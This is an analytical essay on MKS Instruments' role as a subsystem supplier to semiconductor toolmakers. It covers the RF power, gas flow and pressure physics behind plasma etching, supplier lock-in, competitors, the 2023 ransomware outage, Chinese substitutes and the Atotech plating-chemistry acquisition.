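# MKS Instruments as a subsystem chokepoint in chipmaking tools

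## What MKS makes and why chipmaking tools need it

MKS Inc., formerly MKS Instruments, is an American maker of instruments, power supplies, lasers and industrial chemicals, based in Andover, Massachusetts. Its largest market is the semiconductor industry. MKS and similar companies make subsystems, which are self-contained units such as power generators and gas controllers. Toolmakers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and NAURA in China, buy these subsystems and build them into machines, which they sell to chip manufacturers. MKS also sells directly to chip manufacturers and repairs units already in service, so its products matter for maintaining old machines as well as building new ones.

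According to MKS's *Annual Report 2025*, the company was founded in 1961 and has three divisions. The Vacuum Solutions Division makes pressure gauges, gas-flow controllers, power generators and plasma sources. The Photonics Solutions Division makes lasers, optics, precision motion equipment and laser systems that drill circuit boards. The Materials Solutions Division sells plating chemistry and the equipment that uses it, a business MKS entered by buying Atotech in 2022. Semiconductor customers accounted for 43% of revenue in 2025, electronics and packaging customers for 28%, and "specialty industrial" customers, which range from car-parts finishers to research laboratories, for 29%. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue.

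MKS (2026) reported revenue of $3,931 million for 2025, including $1,696 million from the semiconductor market. In August, MKS (2026) reported revenue of $1,248 million for the second quarter of 2026. *What MKS (MKSI) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Edgeman, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $1.41 billion, up 43% from a year earlier, including $638 million from semiconductors.

These sums are small beside those of the large toolmakers, but a supplier's size is a poor guide to how much depends on it. A supplier is a chokepoint if it meets three conditions: the buyer's machine cannot work without the part, the buyer cannot find an adequate substitute soon enough, and a government can withhold the part. Following one plasma etch step through a machine is a good way to examine the first condition, which is a matter of physics and engineering.

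A factory makes a chip by repeatedly adding thin films to a silicon wafer (deposition) and cutting patterns into them (etching). Both steps often take place in a vacuum chamber filled with plasma, a gas in which some of the atoms have lost electrons. During etching, the plasma supplies chemically reactive fragments that attack the film. It also supplies charged atoms (ions), which an electric field drives down onto the wafer so that the cut gets deeper without getting wider.

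### Gas flow and pressure

Pumps first empty the chamber and keep running throughout the step. Gas then enters through mass flow controllers, one for each gas line, as Glew Engineering's *High Purity Gas Panels Part 11 Mass Flow Controllers* describes. Each controller combines a sensor and a valve. In the common thermal type, which MKS's *Mass Flow Technology* explains, a small, fixed share of the gas passes through a heated side tube. The gas carries heat along the tube, making the downstream side warmer than the upstream side. For a given gas and heater power, the temperature difference is proportional to the mass of gas flowing past. The electronics compare the measured flow with the value in the recipe and adjust the valve until the two match.

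The method's weakness is that gases differ in how much heat they carry. Manufacturers normally calibrate a controller with nitrogen and then apply a correction for other gases. Room temperature, supply pressure and the unit's mounting angle also shift the reading. MKS gives a typical accuracy of ±1% of full scale, so on a controller with a range of 500 standard cubic centimetres per minute, the error can reach 5, or 5% of a flow of 100. In deposition, a wrong ratio of gases changes the composition and internal stress of the film. Many etch recipes combine a gas that removes material with one that leaves a protective coating on the side walls, so an error in the ratio makes holes too wide or stops the etch partway down.

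The flow also sets the pressure. Once the chamber pressure is steady, gas leaves as fast as it enters, and the pressure P equals the gas load Q divided by the pumping speed S.

Suppose gas flows in at 100 standard cubic centimetres per minute and a pump removes 100 litres per second. The flow is 0.1 litres per minute at atmospheric pressure (760 Torr), so Q is 0.1 × 760 ÷ 60, or about 1.27 Torr-litres per second. Dividing by 100 litres per second gives a pressure of 0.0127 Torr, or about 13 millitorr, which is roughly one sixty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Critical etch steps run at lower pressures, around 2–3 millitorr according to MKS's *Baratron® Manometer Enables Plasma Etch Process*. To reach 2.5 millitorr at the same gas flow, the pump would have to remove about 500 litres per second.

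A capacitance manometer measures such pressures. A thin diaphragm separates the chamber gas from a sealed vacuum, with an electrode a short distance behind it. Gas pressure bends the diaphragm, which changes the gap to the electrode and therefore the capacitance between the two. The electronics convert this capacitance into a pressure reading. The diaphragm responds only to force, so the reading stays correct when the gas mixture changes during a process. According to MKS's *Capacitance Manometer Physics*, almost every semiconductor process tool has gauges of this kind. MKS sells them, but *Understanding Vacuum Measurement in Etch, Deposition, and EUV Processes*, from another gauge maker, Setra, also describes the technology as widely used.

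Conditions in an etch chamber are hard on a pressure gauge's delicate diaphragm. By-products of the etch can reach the sensor and make its zero point drift, so MKS's *E28H Heated Capacitance Manometers Etch Sensor* recommends a baffle. A gauge's first exposure to fluorine also disturbs its signal. If the zero drifts by 0.2 millitorr, the error is 1.5% at 13 millitorr, which an engineer might tolerate, but 8% at 2.5 millitorr. The control system will then hold the wrong pressure while the display shows the right one. Setra notes that pressure affects the energy of the ions, the chemistry and the shape of the etched hole. Factories also run the same recipe in many chambers at once, and if the gauges disagree, the chambers produce different wafers. A gauge whose reading doesn't depend on the type of gas also can't reveal a faulty flow controller when the total pressure is correct and only the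 mixture is wrong.

### RF power and matching

Once the gas reaches the right pressure, the radio-frequency (RF) power generator switches on and feeds an alternating current, often at 13.56 megahertz, to an electrode or coil. The resulting field accelerates stray electrons, which knock more electrons off the gas atoms, and a plasma forms.

The difficulty lies in getting the power into the plasma. Commercial generators and their cables suit a load with an impedance of 50 ohms, as COMSOL's *Impedance Matching*, a guide to simulating such circuits, explains. Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in an alternating-current circuit. It has a resistive part, which absorbs power, and a reactive part, which stores energy and gives it back. A plasma's impedance is seldom 50 ohms. *INCA*, a 2018 study of a plasma source with an array of coils, reports that the generator's load resistance was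 far below 50 ohms under every condition tested.

When the load's impedance differs from the line's, part of the wave reflects back towards the generator. The reflection coefficient is the load impedance minus the line impedance, divided by their sum. For a plasma of 5 ohms on a 50-ohm line, this is (5 − 50) ÷ (5 + 50), or about −0.82. The reflected share of the power is the square of this coefficient, about 67%. If the generator sends 1,000 watts, about 670 come back and 330 reach the plasma. This calculation leaves out reactance. If the same plasma also has 50 ohms of reactance, the reflected share rises to about 82%.

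Sources disagree somewhat about what happens to the reflected power. *From Basics to Frontiers* (2023), a review of plasma methods for polymer films, gives the usual account, in which a mismatch deprives the plasma of power and may damage the generator. *Understanding Forward and Reflected Power in RF Systems*, from Advanced Energy, MKS's rival in power supplies, counters that reflected power is not inherently wasted, since in a lossless cable it forms a standing wave with the forward power, and that modern generators have protective circuits. This objection applies more to the generator than to the wafer, because an unmatched plasma still receives only a fraction of the power that the generator could have delivered.

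The remedy is a matching network, a circuit between the cable and the chamber. A common design uses one inductor and two adjustable capacitors to cancel the plasma's reactance and transform its resistance, so that the generator has a 50-ohm load. *Consistent simulation of capacitive radio-frequency discharges and external matching networks* (2018) modelled such a circuit at 13.56 megahertz. Matching typically took up to five rounds of adjustment because each change to the circuit also changed the plasma. The final load was 50.01 ohms with almost no reactance. Even with a matching network, some power does not reach the plasma. In *Electrical Characteristics of the GEC Reference Cell with Impedance Matching* (2023), a simulation of a laboratory chamber, the plasma absorbed almost 60% of the generator's output, and the matching network and stray currents consumed the rest.

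The matching has to be adjusted repeatedly, because the plasma's impedance changes whenever the recipe changes the gas, pressure or power. Traditional networks use motors to turn their capacitors. EE Power's *Model Based Frequency Tuning for RF Power* puts the time this takes at seconds, whereas the plasma changes within microseconds. Generator makers have therefore added a second method, which is to shift the generator's frequency slightly. Because the reactance of an inductor or capacitor depends on frequency, this can retune the whole circuit with no moving parts.

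MKS's *Dynamic Frequency Tuning (DFT)* describes one version, which retunes in under 50 microseconds, and reports several trials of it on a 150-watt plasma. In one trial, MKS lowered the chamber pressure from 100 millitorr to 4 and raised it again. Reflected power stayed below 1 watt with the fast tuning on. With it off, reflected power climbed to 120 watts and the plasma eventually went out. When MKS changed only the gas flow, reflected power averaged 21 watts without the fast tuning and was under 0.6 watts with it. The trials show that a mismatch can extinguish the plasma, but they are a seller's demonstrations at a small fraction of the power in a production etch tool, and they don't show how MKS compares with its competitors.

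Smaller power errors leave the plasma burning but spoil the wafer. Etch rate and film thickness depend on the plasma's density, and so on the power it absorbs. Advanced Energy's *Fine-Tuning for the Future* lists consistent etch rates and uniform films among the benefits of a good match. Some of these errors are hard to notice. *The RF Delivery Path*, by Bird, a maker of RF measuring equipment, describes a kinked cable that absorbed power on the way to the chamber and also weakened the reflected wave on the way back, so a technician who checked only the reflection would have thought the system was working properly.

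### Cleaning, and how necessary each part is

Reactions leave deposits on the chamber walls as well as on the wafer. If these deposits build up, they alter the chemistry in the chamber, and flakes can fall onto later wafers. One way to remove them is with a remote plasma source, which creates reactive gas in a separate unit and sends it into the chamber. The gas turns the deposits into vapour, which the pumps carry off. MKS also makes these sources, which deposition tools use heavily.

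The parts do not all pass the first test equally well. Without an RF generator and some form of matching, there is no usable plasma and the machine does nothing. Without flow controllers and a pressure gauge, it might run, but no factory could sell its output. The remote plasma source is the least essential, since a tool can also clean itself with plasma in the main chamber. An older patent, *Plasma chamber with fixed RF matching*, mentions chamber cleaning among the uses of the main RF supply. The same patent proposes removing the adjustable matching network, which it describes as bulky, expensive and unreliable. Engineers can sometimes avoid a particular version of a part while still needing its function.

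The first condition is also easy to meet, because a tool contains many parts, from several suppliers, that it cannot work without. According to Edgeman, MKS chief executive John Lee said in November 2026 that shortages of critical parts from other companies could eventually limit customers' ability to finish their tools, and that MKS's own shipments might suffer as a result. MKS's main vacuum and power products clearly meet the condition because etch and deposition tools need products of that type, but this does not establish that the tools need the ones MKS makes.

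### Deep holes, AI chips and memory

Newer chips have made RF power requirements harder to meet. The clearest example is 3D NAND, the flash memory in solid-state drives, which stacks its memory cells in layers. To connect the cells, an etch tool must cut very narrow "channel holes" through the whole stack. The higher a hole's aspect ratio (its depth relative to its width), the fewer ions reach the bottom. Stray ions hit the side walls and make the hole bulge or bend, and debris has to travel farther to get out.

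Process engineers address this in several ways, most of which put more strain on the power supply. Higher power at a low frequency drives the ions harder. Lower pressure lets them travel further without a collision. Switching the power on and off rapidly gives debris and electric charge time to escape between pulses. MKS's *KEINOS RF Plasma Generators* describes the resulting hardware, which delivers up to 13 kilowatts at about 2 megahertz, pulses as many as 50,000 times per second, and keeps output within 1% of the set value. The older patent on fixed matching put the power for etching at 2 kilowatts.

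At 50,000 pulses per second, one cycle lasts 20 microseconds. The plasma's impedance changes within every cycle, and a motor-driven capacitor is too slow to follow it. In a trial with two pulsed frequencies, MKS measured more than half the power reflected without its fast tuning and less than 1 watt with it. MKS's *KEINOS™ 2 MHz 5 kW, 11 kW & 13 kW RF Plasma Generators* states that the faster tuning shortens the time the plasma takes to settle when a tool etches channel holes.

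Some commercial evidence suggests that memory makers pay for such improvements. In his letter to shareholders in the 2025 annual report, Lee attributed part of the year's growth to NAND, where customers were upgrading equipment to make devices with higher aspect ratios, and described MKS's RF power systems as key to those upgrades. As chief executive, he is not a neutral judge of how important MKS's products are, but the sales he reports are consistent with the physics.

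The transistors in advanced logic chips, the processors that do the computing, are small three-dimensional structures. Manufacturers increasingly shape them with atomic layer etching and atomic layer deposition, which remove or add roughly one layer of atoms per cycle. Each cycle changes the gas, and often the pressure and power. The steps are so short that the time a plasma takes to settle is a large share of the process, and a few seconds of poor matching could spoil several steps in a row.

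MKS contributes to the production of AI chips and depends on it. An AI accelerator combines an advanced logic chip with high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of DRAM chips (the ordinary working memory of a computer). Vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias run through the stack, and making them also requires etching deep holes. MKS lists these vias, 3D NAND and the fin-shaped transistors of logic chips among the uses of its RF technology. Edgeman reported that the company's chief financial officer, Ram Mayampurath, credited the 54% rise in semiconductor revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to demand from DRAM and logic, as well as more NAND upgrades. DRAM also goes into phones and ordinary servers, so the sales figures support a link to AI memory but don't show how large it is.

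### What "over 85%" measures

MKS describes itself as the broadest supplier of critical subsystems for wafer fabrication equipment, the machines that process wafers, and says that it "address[es] over 85% of the market". This means that the types of machine for which MKS offers at least one product make up more than 85% of the market, not that MKS has that share of sales.

Much of that breadth comes from outside the etch chamber. MKS renamed its semiconductor range from "Surround the Chamber" to "Surround the Wafer" after expanding with its lasers and optics into lithography (which prints the circuit patterns), measurement and inspection. The 85% figure doesn't show how much of each machine MKS supplies, since a firm that sold only one gauge for each type of machine could claim the same figure.

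## How hard it is to replace MKS

Toolmakers have designed many MKS parts into particular models of machine. Such a part is hard to replace in that model, even if several companies make something similar, because the toolmaker has to test the machine again with the new part. MKS also has a large share of the RF power market, but this alone doesn't show that it is hard to replace, since customers may have good alternatives and merely prefer its products. A part that nobody else can make would be hard to replace in any machine, but there is little sign that MKS makes a vacuum or power product that nobody else could supply.

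### Market share in RF power

Independent estimates of MKS's market position are several years old. The research firm TechInsights ranked MKS first in RF power supplies for 2021, according to Power Electronics World's *MKS Becomes Market Leader in RF Power Supplies*. MKS's market share rose by almost one percentage point in 2021 and almost ten in 2020. MKS (2021) said its semiconductor revenue grew by almost 50% in 2020, while industry spending on equipment grew by 19%.

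If MKS gained ten percentage points of market share from its competitors in a year, this would count against lock-in only if toolmakers had switched suppliers. The share may instead have shifted because machines that already contained MKS generators sold better than others.

*半导体射频电源专题* (朱 and 张, 2024), a Chinese broker's report on RF power supplies, puts the world market for semiconductor use at $726 million in 2022. MKS, Advanced Energy and Japan's Daihen together held about 53% of it, an average of about 18% each. On these figures, MKS is a leading supplier in a concentrated market but far from a monopoly.

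Such figures depend heavily on what the analyst counts. The same report valued the Chinese market, including Taiwan, at $97 million in 2022. 华金证券's *恒运昌（688785.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2026), a note from the broker Huajin Securities, cites an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that the mainland Chinese market was worth 6.56 billion yuan in 2024. That is roughly $900 million, more than the first report's estimate for the whole world in 2022, and growth can't explain the gap. Frost & Sullivan's figure is for RF power "systems", which may include matching networks and other equipment sold with the generator, so market shares based on the two estimates can't be compared directly.

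### Qualification and copy exact

Lock-in begins when a toolmaker designs a new machine. Suppliers work with its engineers early on, adapting their products to the new process and competing for a place in the design, which can take years to win. *What Advanced Energy Industries (AEIS) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Rich, 2026) reports that Advanced Energy won several plasma-power contracts for advanced chips in the third quarter of 2026 after multiyear development, and expects revenue from them to begin in 2027.

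A supplier whose part is chosen for a new tool may keep its place for a long time. MKS says that new products designed by equipment makers have historically had a lifespan of five to fifteen years, and that new customers usually require a lengthy qualification period before they order in volume. Some chip manufacturers also tell toolmakers whose parts to use in the machines for their factories.

Many customers go further and insist on "copy exact", which means that once they approve a tool or process, every later copy must use the same parts. They do this because the process is sensitive to differences between parts. Two generators with the same rated power and frequency may respond differently when the plasma changes, and an engineer would then have to adjust the recipe and check the wafers again. A factory that runs one recipe in dozens of chambers has good reason to avoid this.

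The rule also constrains MKS. Some of its components come from a single supplier because its customers demand exact copies, and changing a component could force MKS to redesign a product and have it approved again. Customers may even require new approval when MKS moves an unchanged product to another factory. Advanced Energy has the same problem with its new plant in Thailand. In November 2026 the plant was already producing for data-centre customers, but two of the company's top semiconductor customers had yet to approve it and were expected to take another two to three months.

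This lock-in is technical rather than contractual, as none of MKS's significant customers has agreed to buy a minimum quantity. Copy exact is also the customer's own rule, and a customer that could no longer get the original part could relax it. Doing so would take engineering time, reduce production during testing and perhaps spoil some wafers. Each new generation of tools also gives rivals another chance to compete, though a supplier that has just lost a place in a long-lived model may have to wait many years for that chance.

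### Rival suppliers

In their annual reports, MKS and Advanced Energy list the following main competitors for the parts around an etch or deposition chamber.

| Type of part | Rivals to MKS |
|---|---|
| RF and other plasma power | Advanced Energy (US), Daihen (Japan), Comet (Switzerland), Trumpf Hüttinger (Germany) |
| Remote plasma and reactive gas sources | Advanced Energy (US) |
| Pressure measurement and control | Inficon (Switzerland) |
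| Gas flow controllers and valves | Horiba and Hitachi (Japan), Brooks Instrument (US), VAT (Switzerland) |

Neither company names a Korean competitor for these parts, although MKS does name one, EO Technics, in laser systems for circuit boards. MKS also points out that no single competitor matches its whole range. A toolmaker doesn't need one that does, because it can buy its gauges from one company and its generators from another. But if MKS disappeared altogether, the toolmaker would have to qualify several new suppliers at once.

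At the end of 2025 MKS owned 585 US patents and 2,217 foreign ones. These may stop a competitor from copying a particular design, but other companies still sell generators, gauges and flow controllers.

MKS also warns investors that customers who have relied on one or a few suppliers might add another, and that customers might make competing parts themselves. The warning confirms that some customers have relied on very few suppliers, but it doesn't show that either change is happening on a large scale, because companies try to list every risk they can think of.

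### Advanced Energy

MKS's closest rival in power equipment is Advanced Energy, based in Denver. Its chipmaking products include plasma power supplies, remote plasma sources, high-voltage supplies and sensors. The company reported semiconductor equipment revenue of $743.8 million in 2023, $792.5 million in 2024 and $839.9 million in 2025. Rich puts the figure for the third quarter of 2026 at a record $322 million, up 64% from a year earlier.

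MKS's semiconductor revenue was about twice Advanced Energy's, both in 2025 and in that quarter. But MKS's revenue also includes gauges, flow controllers, lasers and optics, while Advanced Energy sells mostly power equipment. In plasma power alone, the two companies may be close to equal.

MKS and Advanced Energy are not equally strong in every process. Advanced Energy's *Form 10-K* (2026) claims a leading share in deposition and conductor etch, which cuts silicon and metals, and a lower share in dielectric etch, which cuts insulators such as silicon dioxide. The channel holes in 3D NAND run through stacks made largely of insulating material, and MKS promotes its newer generators for etching these holes. A toolmaker would probably find MKS harder to replace there than in conductor etch. Advanced Energy is targeting dielectric etch for growth, so this advantage may not last.

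MKS has recently been the challenger in conductor etch. Edgeman reports that in 2026 MKS won an order for pulsed direct-current power, in which the supply switches rapidly on and off, and displaced an incumbent at an existing customer. MKS chief executive John Lee declined to give a figure for the win but expected it to be significant. Edgeman does not name the incumbent. Advanced Energy is an obvious candidate because it is strong in conductor etch, but that is only a guess. The win shows that an incumbent in chipmaking power can be replaced, and the same could happen to MKS. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a supplier can be replaced, because a toolmaker that chooses a new supplier after a long evaluation is in a very different position from one whose deliveries have just stopped.

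Advanced Energy depends heavily on three customers, which supplied 23%, 19% and 12% of its revenue in 2025. The company does not name them. Applied Materials and Lam Research may well be among them, but data centres brought in about a third of revenue that year, so some of the three may have nothing to do with chipmaking tools.

### Customer concentration

MKS appears to be much less dependent on large customers. No customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in 2023, 2024 or 2025, and its top ten customers together accounted for 30%, 32% and 35% in those years respectively.

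In its annual report for 2021, before it bought Atotech, MKS named Lam Research and Applied Materials as its two largest customers, with about 27% of revenue between them. Its ten largest customers accounted for 47% of revenue that year, up from 44% in 2020 and 33% in 2019, and more than 90% of the revenue from those ten came from the semiconductor market. That market supplied 62% of MKS's revenue in 2021, so Lam and Applied must have accounted for about 44% of its semiconductor sales.

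Atotech brought in many customers who buy plating chemistry, which made each toolmaker a smaller share of MKS's total revenue. The semiconductor business's dependence on toolmakers may have changed very little. Two customers that each accounted for just under 10% of total revenue in 2025 could together have bought up to about $786 million of products, or 46% of MKS's semiconductor revenue. The true figure may be much lower, but the 10% threshold doesn't rule out a semiconductor business as concentrated as it was in 2021.

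These percentages measure how much MKS depends on its customers, not how much they depend on MKS. A toolmaker that accounts for 8% of MKS's revenue might buy all its generators from MKS or only a few. Large buyers have the money and engineers to develop a second source, and a supplier that depends on them has an incentive to keep prices reasonable, but neither helps a toolmaker much if deliveries stop suddenly.

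### The 2023 ransomware attack

Something close to this happened in February 2023, when MKS temporarily suspended operations at some of its sites after discovering on the 3rd that attackers had encrypted some of its computer systems. MKS (2023) announced that the attack had hampered orders, shipping and service in its vacuum and photonics divisions, which supply parts for chipmaking tools. The Materials Solutions Division, the plating business that was formerly Atotech, carried on as normal.

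On 27 February, more than three weeks after discovering the attack, MKS still expected to need several more weeks to restore manufacturing and service (MKS, 2023). It estimated that the attack would cut first-quarter revenue by at least $200 million from the roughly $1 billion it had expected. By 3 May, its operations were running again worldwide (MKS, 2023). First-quarter revenue was $794 million, about $206 million below the earlier expectation.

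MKS's semiconductor revenue fell by 39% from the previous quarter, from $503 million to $309 million. Falling demand contributed to the drop along with the attack, and semiconductor revenue fell by 28% over 2023 as a whole. MKS expected to recover most of the missing sales by the end of June. Its net costs from the attack were about $15 million for the year.

The effects probably reached at least one large customer, Applied Materials. It warned in February that a disruption at a major supplier would cost it $250 million in sales in its next quarter, though it expected to make up the revenue later. Applied did not name the supplier, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that several industry analysts identified it as MKS, and BNN Bloomberg made the same connection. The timing fits and no other candidate is as plausible, but this is still an inference.

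If the supplier was MKS, Applied's delayed sales alone were larger than MKS's shortfall across all its customers. This is expected when a missing part holds up a whole machine, which sells for far more than the part. The delay shows that Applied, one of the world's largest toolmakers, could not fully cover the gap from its stocks or other suppliers within a few weeks.

The 2023 outage is poor evidence about a permanent cutoff. Customers knew that MKS was repairing its systems and would soon be back, so they had little reason to start qualifying replacements, which might have taken longer than the outage. If MKS's parts were permanently unavailable, toolmakers would begin redesigning their machines, chip manufacturers would have a reason to relax their copy-exact rules, and rivals would have a reason to build more capacity. The early months could still be worse than in 2023, as stocks ran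 out and broken units went unrepaired. A cyberattack on a supplier also affects all its customers without warning, whereas government restrictions usually apply to particular buyers, who may have expected them and stockpiled parts.

How long a permanent cutoff would hurt depends partly on how much rivals could increase production. Suppose half of MKS's semiconductor revenue of $638 million in the third quarter of 2026 came from power products. To replace them all, Advanced Energy would have to double its semiconductor business while it was already expanding to meet demand. It expects its Thai factory to add capacity for more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but it needs some of that capacity for data centres. Rivals could replace MKS's products much more easily if the cutoff affected only a few buyers.

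### Chinese substitutes

Chinese toolmakers have the strongest reason to look for substitutes, because US export rules restrict their access to American parts. Those rules can also apply to Advanced Energy, another American supplier, so switching to it may not help. The toolmakers need suppliers in Japan, Europe or China.

The best-documented Chinese candidate to replace MKS in RF power is Shenzhen Hengyunchang Vacuum Technology (恒运昌). Its draft listing prospectus, *招股说明书（申报稿）*, states that MKS and Advanced Energy have long dominated the Chinese market. It cites a Frost & Sullivan estimate that Chinese companies supplied less than 7% of the RF power systems used in mainland China's semiconductor industry in 2023. Huajin Securities puts the 2024 figure at less than 12%.

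It is hard to tell from Frost & Sullivan's estimate how much Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign suppliers, because the estimate may include generators that arrive inside imported machines. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the Chinese share of chipmaking equipment bought in China at 9.6% in 2023 and cites another estimate of 15%. If Frost & Sullivan counted the imported generators, a domestic share just under 7% could mean that Chinese toolmakers already bought about half of their RF power equipment, or more, from Chinese suppliers. If it left them out, Chinese toolmakers bought more than nine-tenths from abroad. Hengyunchang's description of foreign dominance fits the second reading better, but the company is raising money to replace foreign suppliers and so has an interest in stressing how dominant they are.

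Hengyunchang's growth has been uneven. Its revenue rose from 158 million yuan in 2022 to 541 million in 2024. The 2024 figure equals about 8% of Frost & Sullivan's estimate of the market that year, although some of the revenue came from other products. Management then forecast a fall of 5–10% for 2025. According to 恒运昌 (2026), revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 12% lower than a year earlier and net profit was down by half. A policy of buying local parts therefore doesn't guarantee steady growth for the companies that make them. The decline doesn't prove that Chinese toolmakers are going back to foreign parts, since they may have been using up stocks or buying from other Chinese suppliers.

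The company also has far less to spend on catching up. It spent about 22 million yuan (roughly $3 million) on research in that quarter. Advanced Energy spent $232 million on research in 2025 across all its businesses, an average of $58 million a quarter.

恒运昌's *2025年年度报告* (2025 annual report) lists Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition tools, as both a shareholder and a customer. This relationship is an advantage for 恒运昌, because a toolmaker that owns part of its supplier has an extra reason to accept the cost and delay of qualifying a new generator.

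Chinese substitutes are most credible for mature processes, which make chips with features of about 28 nanometres and larger. GMT8 Press reports that Hengyunchang's second-generation products support 28-nanometre processes, and that the company has since launched a third generation. It also mentions very strict requirements for "precise replication" in production, similar to copy exact. A supplier must therefore make thousands of units that behave alike, which is harder than building one good prototype.

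Chinese toolmakers work almost entirely at the mature end of the market, according to CSIS, so a domestic generator can be useful to them without matching MKS's best. Advanced processes are more demanding, and a Chinese supplier would have to show that its generators can meet those demands on production wafers, month after month, before a chip manufacturer could treat them as equivalent to MKS's.

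The figures for RF power can't be applied to flow controllers. NAURA, a toolmaker, makes its own flow controllers through a subsidiary, Sevenstar. Chinese buyers who can't get them from MKS can also turn to Horiba and Hitachi in Japan, which compete with MKS in gas delivery. The main suppliers of RF generators outside the United States are Daihen, Comet and Trumpf Hüttinger. A Chinese toolmaker that switched to any of these companies would still have to qualify the new part in its machines.

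## The Atotech acquisition and dependence on plating chemistry

Atotech, the Berlin company that MKS bought in 2022, sells chemicals for coating surfaces with metal and the machines that use them. Makers of circuit boards and chip packages use these products to plate copper. Car and household appliance manufacturers use others for decorative and rust-resistant coatings, or to prepare metal for painting. Plating baths need regular topping up, whereas a power generator can run for years after delivery, so losing a supplier of plating chemicals would disrupt a factory much sooner than losing a supplier of generators.

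### How copper plating works

A circuit board is a stack of copper patterns with insulating sheets between them. Small holes called vias, lined or filled with copper, connect one layer to another. A laser drills the smallest vias, which are about a tenth of a millimetre wide or less, through the insulation and stops at the copper underneath. The factory then cleans out the resin that the laser smeared inside.

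Electroplating needs a surface that conducts electricity, and the wall of the hole is an insulator. The first bath is therefore "electroless", meaning it deposits copper without an outside current. The factory coats the wall with specks of palladium, a precious metal that acts as a catalyst, and dips the board in a solution of copper ions and a reducing agent, often formaldehyde. At the palladium, the reducing agent gives up electrons to the copper ions, which become solid metal. The new copper catalyses the same reaction, so the film spreads until it covers the wall. The film is usually less than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick.

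This seed layer is too thin to carry much current in the finished board, but it is enough to start electroplating. In the second bath, the factory connects the board to the negative terminal of a power supply, and each copper ion takes up two electrons and becomes metal. By Faraday's law, the copper thickens at a rate of jM ÷ (2Fρ), where j is the current per unit area, M the mass of a mole of copper, F the charge of a mole of electrons and ρ the density of copper. At 2 amps per square decimetre, a common setting, the copper grows about 0.44 micrometres a minute, so 20 micrometres take about 45 minutes.

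In a plain copper solution, copper grows fastest at the mouth of the via, because the current is strongest there and fresh copper ions reach it more easily than the bottom. The copper can close the mouth and leave an empty pocket below, which weakens the connection and may cause it to crack when the board heats up.

Additives reverse this pattern so that the hole fills from the bottom up. Suppressors, large molecules such as polyethylene glycol, stick to the copper and slow its growth. Accelerators, small sulphur compounds, displace the suppressors and speed growth up. As the bottom of the hole fills, its surface shrinks and the accelerator molecules on it become more concentrated, so copper grows faster there than outside the hole. Levellers collect at the rim and other exposed spots and slow growth there.

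The additives make up a tiny part of the bath and break down in use, so the factory has to measure and replenish them and eventually discard the solution. Copper and acid are commodities, so much of what a chemistry supplier sells is the additive recipe and help keeping it balanced. MKS says its chemical production is mostly mixing substances and metals into solutions. That mixing should be easy to reproduce, so a rival's main obstacles are likely to be the formula and the customer's approval.

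### More layers for AI servers

AI chips exchange data with memory and with each other over thousands of connections and draw very large currents. Tracks in the same layer can't cross, fast signals need a sheet of copper nearby to limit interference, and the power supply needs broad sheets of its own. When a board's existing layers run out of room, its designers add more. They do the same with package substrates, the small, very fine boards between a chip and the main board. *MKS' Atotech and ESI to Showcase Advanced PCB Solutions at TPCA 2026* (2026), an MKS press release carried by DIGITIMES, attributes the demand for such boards to AI's need for denser connections, more bandwidth and more power.

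Each added layer means more copper to plate, so a supplier can sell more chemistry even if the number of boards stays the same. Added layers also make defects more expensive. If each layer has a 99% chance of coming out right and a single fault ruins the board, about 90% of 10-layer boards are good, but only 74% of 30-layer boards are. Real factories catch some faults before they join the layers together, but the calculation shows why a factory would be reluctant to change a bath that works.

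MKS also makes the laser drills, through Electro Scientific Industries (ESI), which it bought in 2019. The shape of a hole and the residue left in it affect how well copper sticks to the hole and fills it, so a company that supplies both the laser and the plating bath can adjust one to suit the other. This is convenient for customers, but they can still drill with a laser from Mitsubishi Electric or Via Mechanics and plate with Atotech's chemistry.

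MKS's established drilling business is in flexible boards, but servers use rigid ones. According to Edgeman, MKS won new orders for rigid-board lasers in the third quarter of 2026, and chief executive John Lee saw an opportunity to gain market share because the industry was short of capacity. MKS has therefore only partly carried out its plan to combine lasers and chemistry for AI servers.

### The deal and its cost

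MKS (2021) announced the purchase on 1 July 2021. Atotech's shareholders were to receive $16.20 in cash and 0.0552 of an MKS share for each Atotech share. This valued Atotech's shares at $5.1 billion and the whole business, including its debt, at about $6.5 billion, more than five times its 2020 revenue of $1.2 billion. CHEManager's *MKS Buys Germany's Atotech* (2021) reports that the private equity firm Carlyle owned 79% of Atotech and had listed it on the stock market only that February. Lee said the deal would bring recurring revenue from consumables, the chemicals that factories use up and reorder.

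MKS expected to complete the purchase by the end of 2021, but it took until August 2022, mainly because of China's merger regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation. In December, MKS (2021) reported that 12 of the 13 competition authorities whose consent it needed had approved the deal or were about to, leaving only China. The following April, MKS (2022) disclosed that the companies had withdrawn and refiled their application in China to give the regulator more time. They also moved their own deadline from March to September. Dealreporter, a news service that covers mergers, wrote that third parties had complained about the deal. On 28 July, MKS (2022) announced that the regulator had approved the deal without conditions.

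When the deal closed on 17 August, MKS (2022) put the price at about $4.4 billion in cash and shares. The terms had not changed since 2021, so the drop from $5.1 billion reflects a fall in MKS's share price. Interest rates had risen during the wait, which made the purchase more expensive to finance, and the economy had worsened. MKS therefore expected the deal to increase its adjusted earnings per share only in 2024, instead of within a year as it had first forecast.

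In 2021 MKS forecast that the combined company would have $5.3 billion of debt at closing, a little under four times its expected annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. MKS still had about $3.9 billion of debt on its balance sheet at the end of June 2026, according to its second-quarter results. Interest cost it $38 million that quarter, down from $55 million a year earlier.

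In 2023 MKS recorded $1.9 billion of impairments on two businesses it had bought, Atotech and ESI. An impairment is a non-cash charge that a company records when it no longer expects a business to earn enough to justify its value in the accounts. The $1.9 billion covers both businesses, so the charge for Atotech alone was smaller.

The impairments are compatible with strong customer lock-in, because a factory that keeps the same plating bath may still buy less chemistry if it makes fewer boards.

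### Chemistry as a chokepoint

Plating chemistry easily meets the first condition for a chokepoint, since a board factory can't plate copper without it. Cutting off the supply would also take effect faster than cutting off generators, because a plating line has to stop soon after its additives run out, while a chipmaking tool can keep running until its generator fails.

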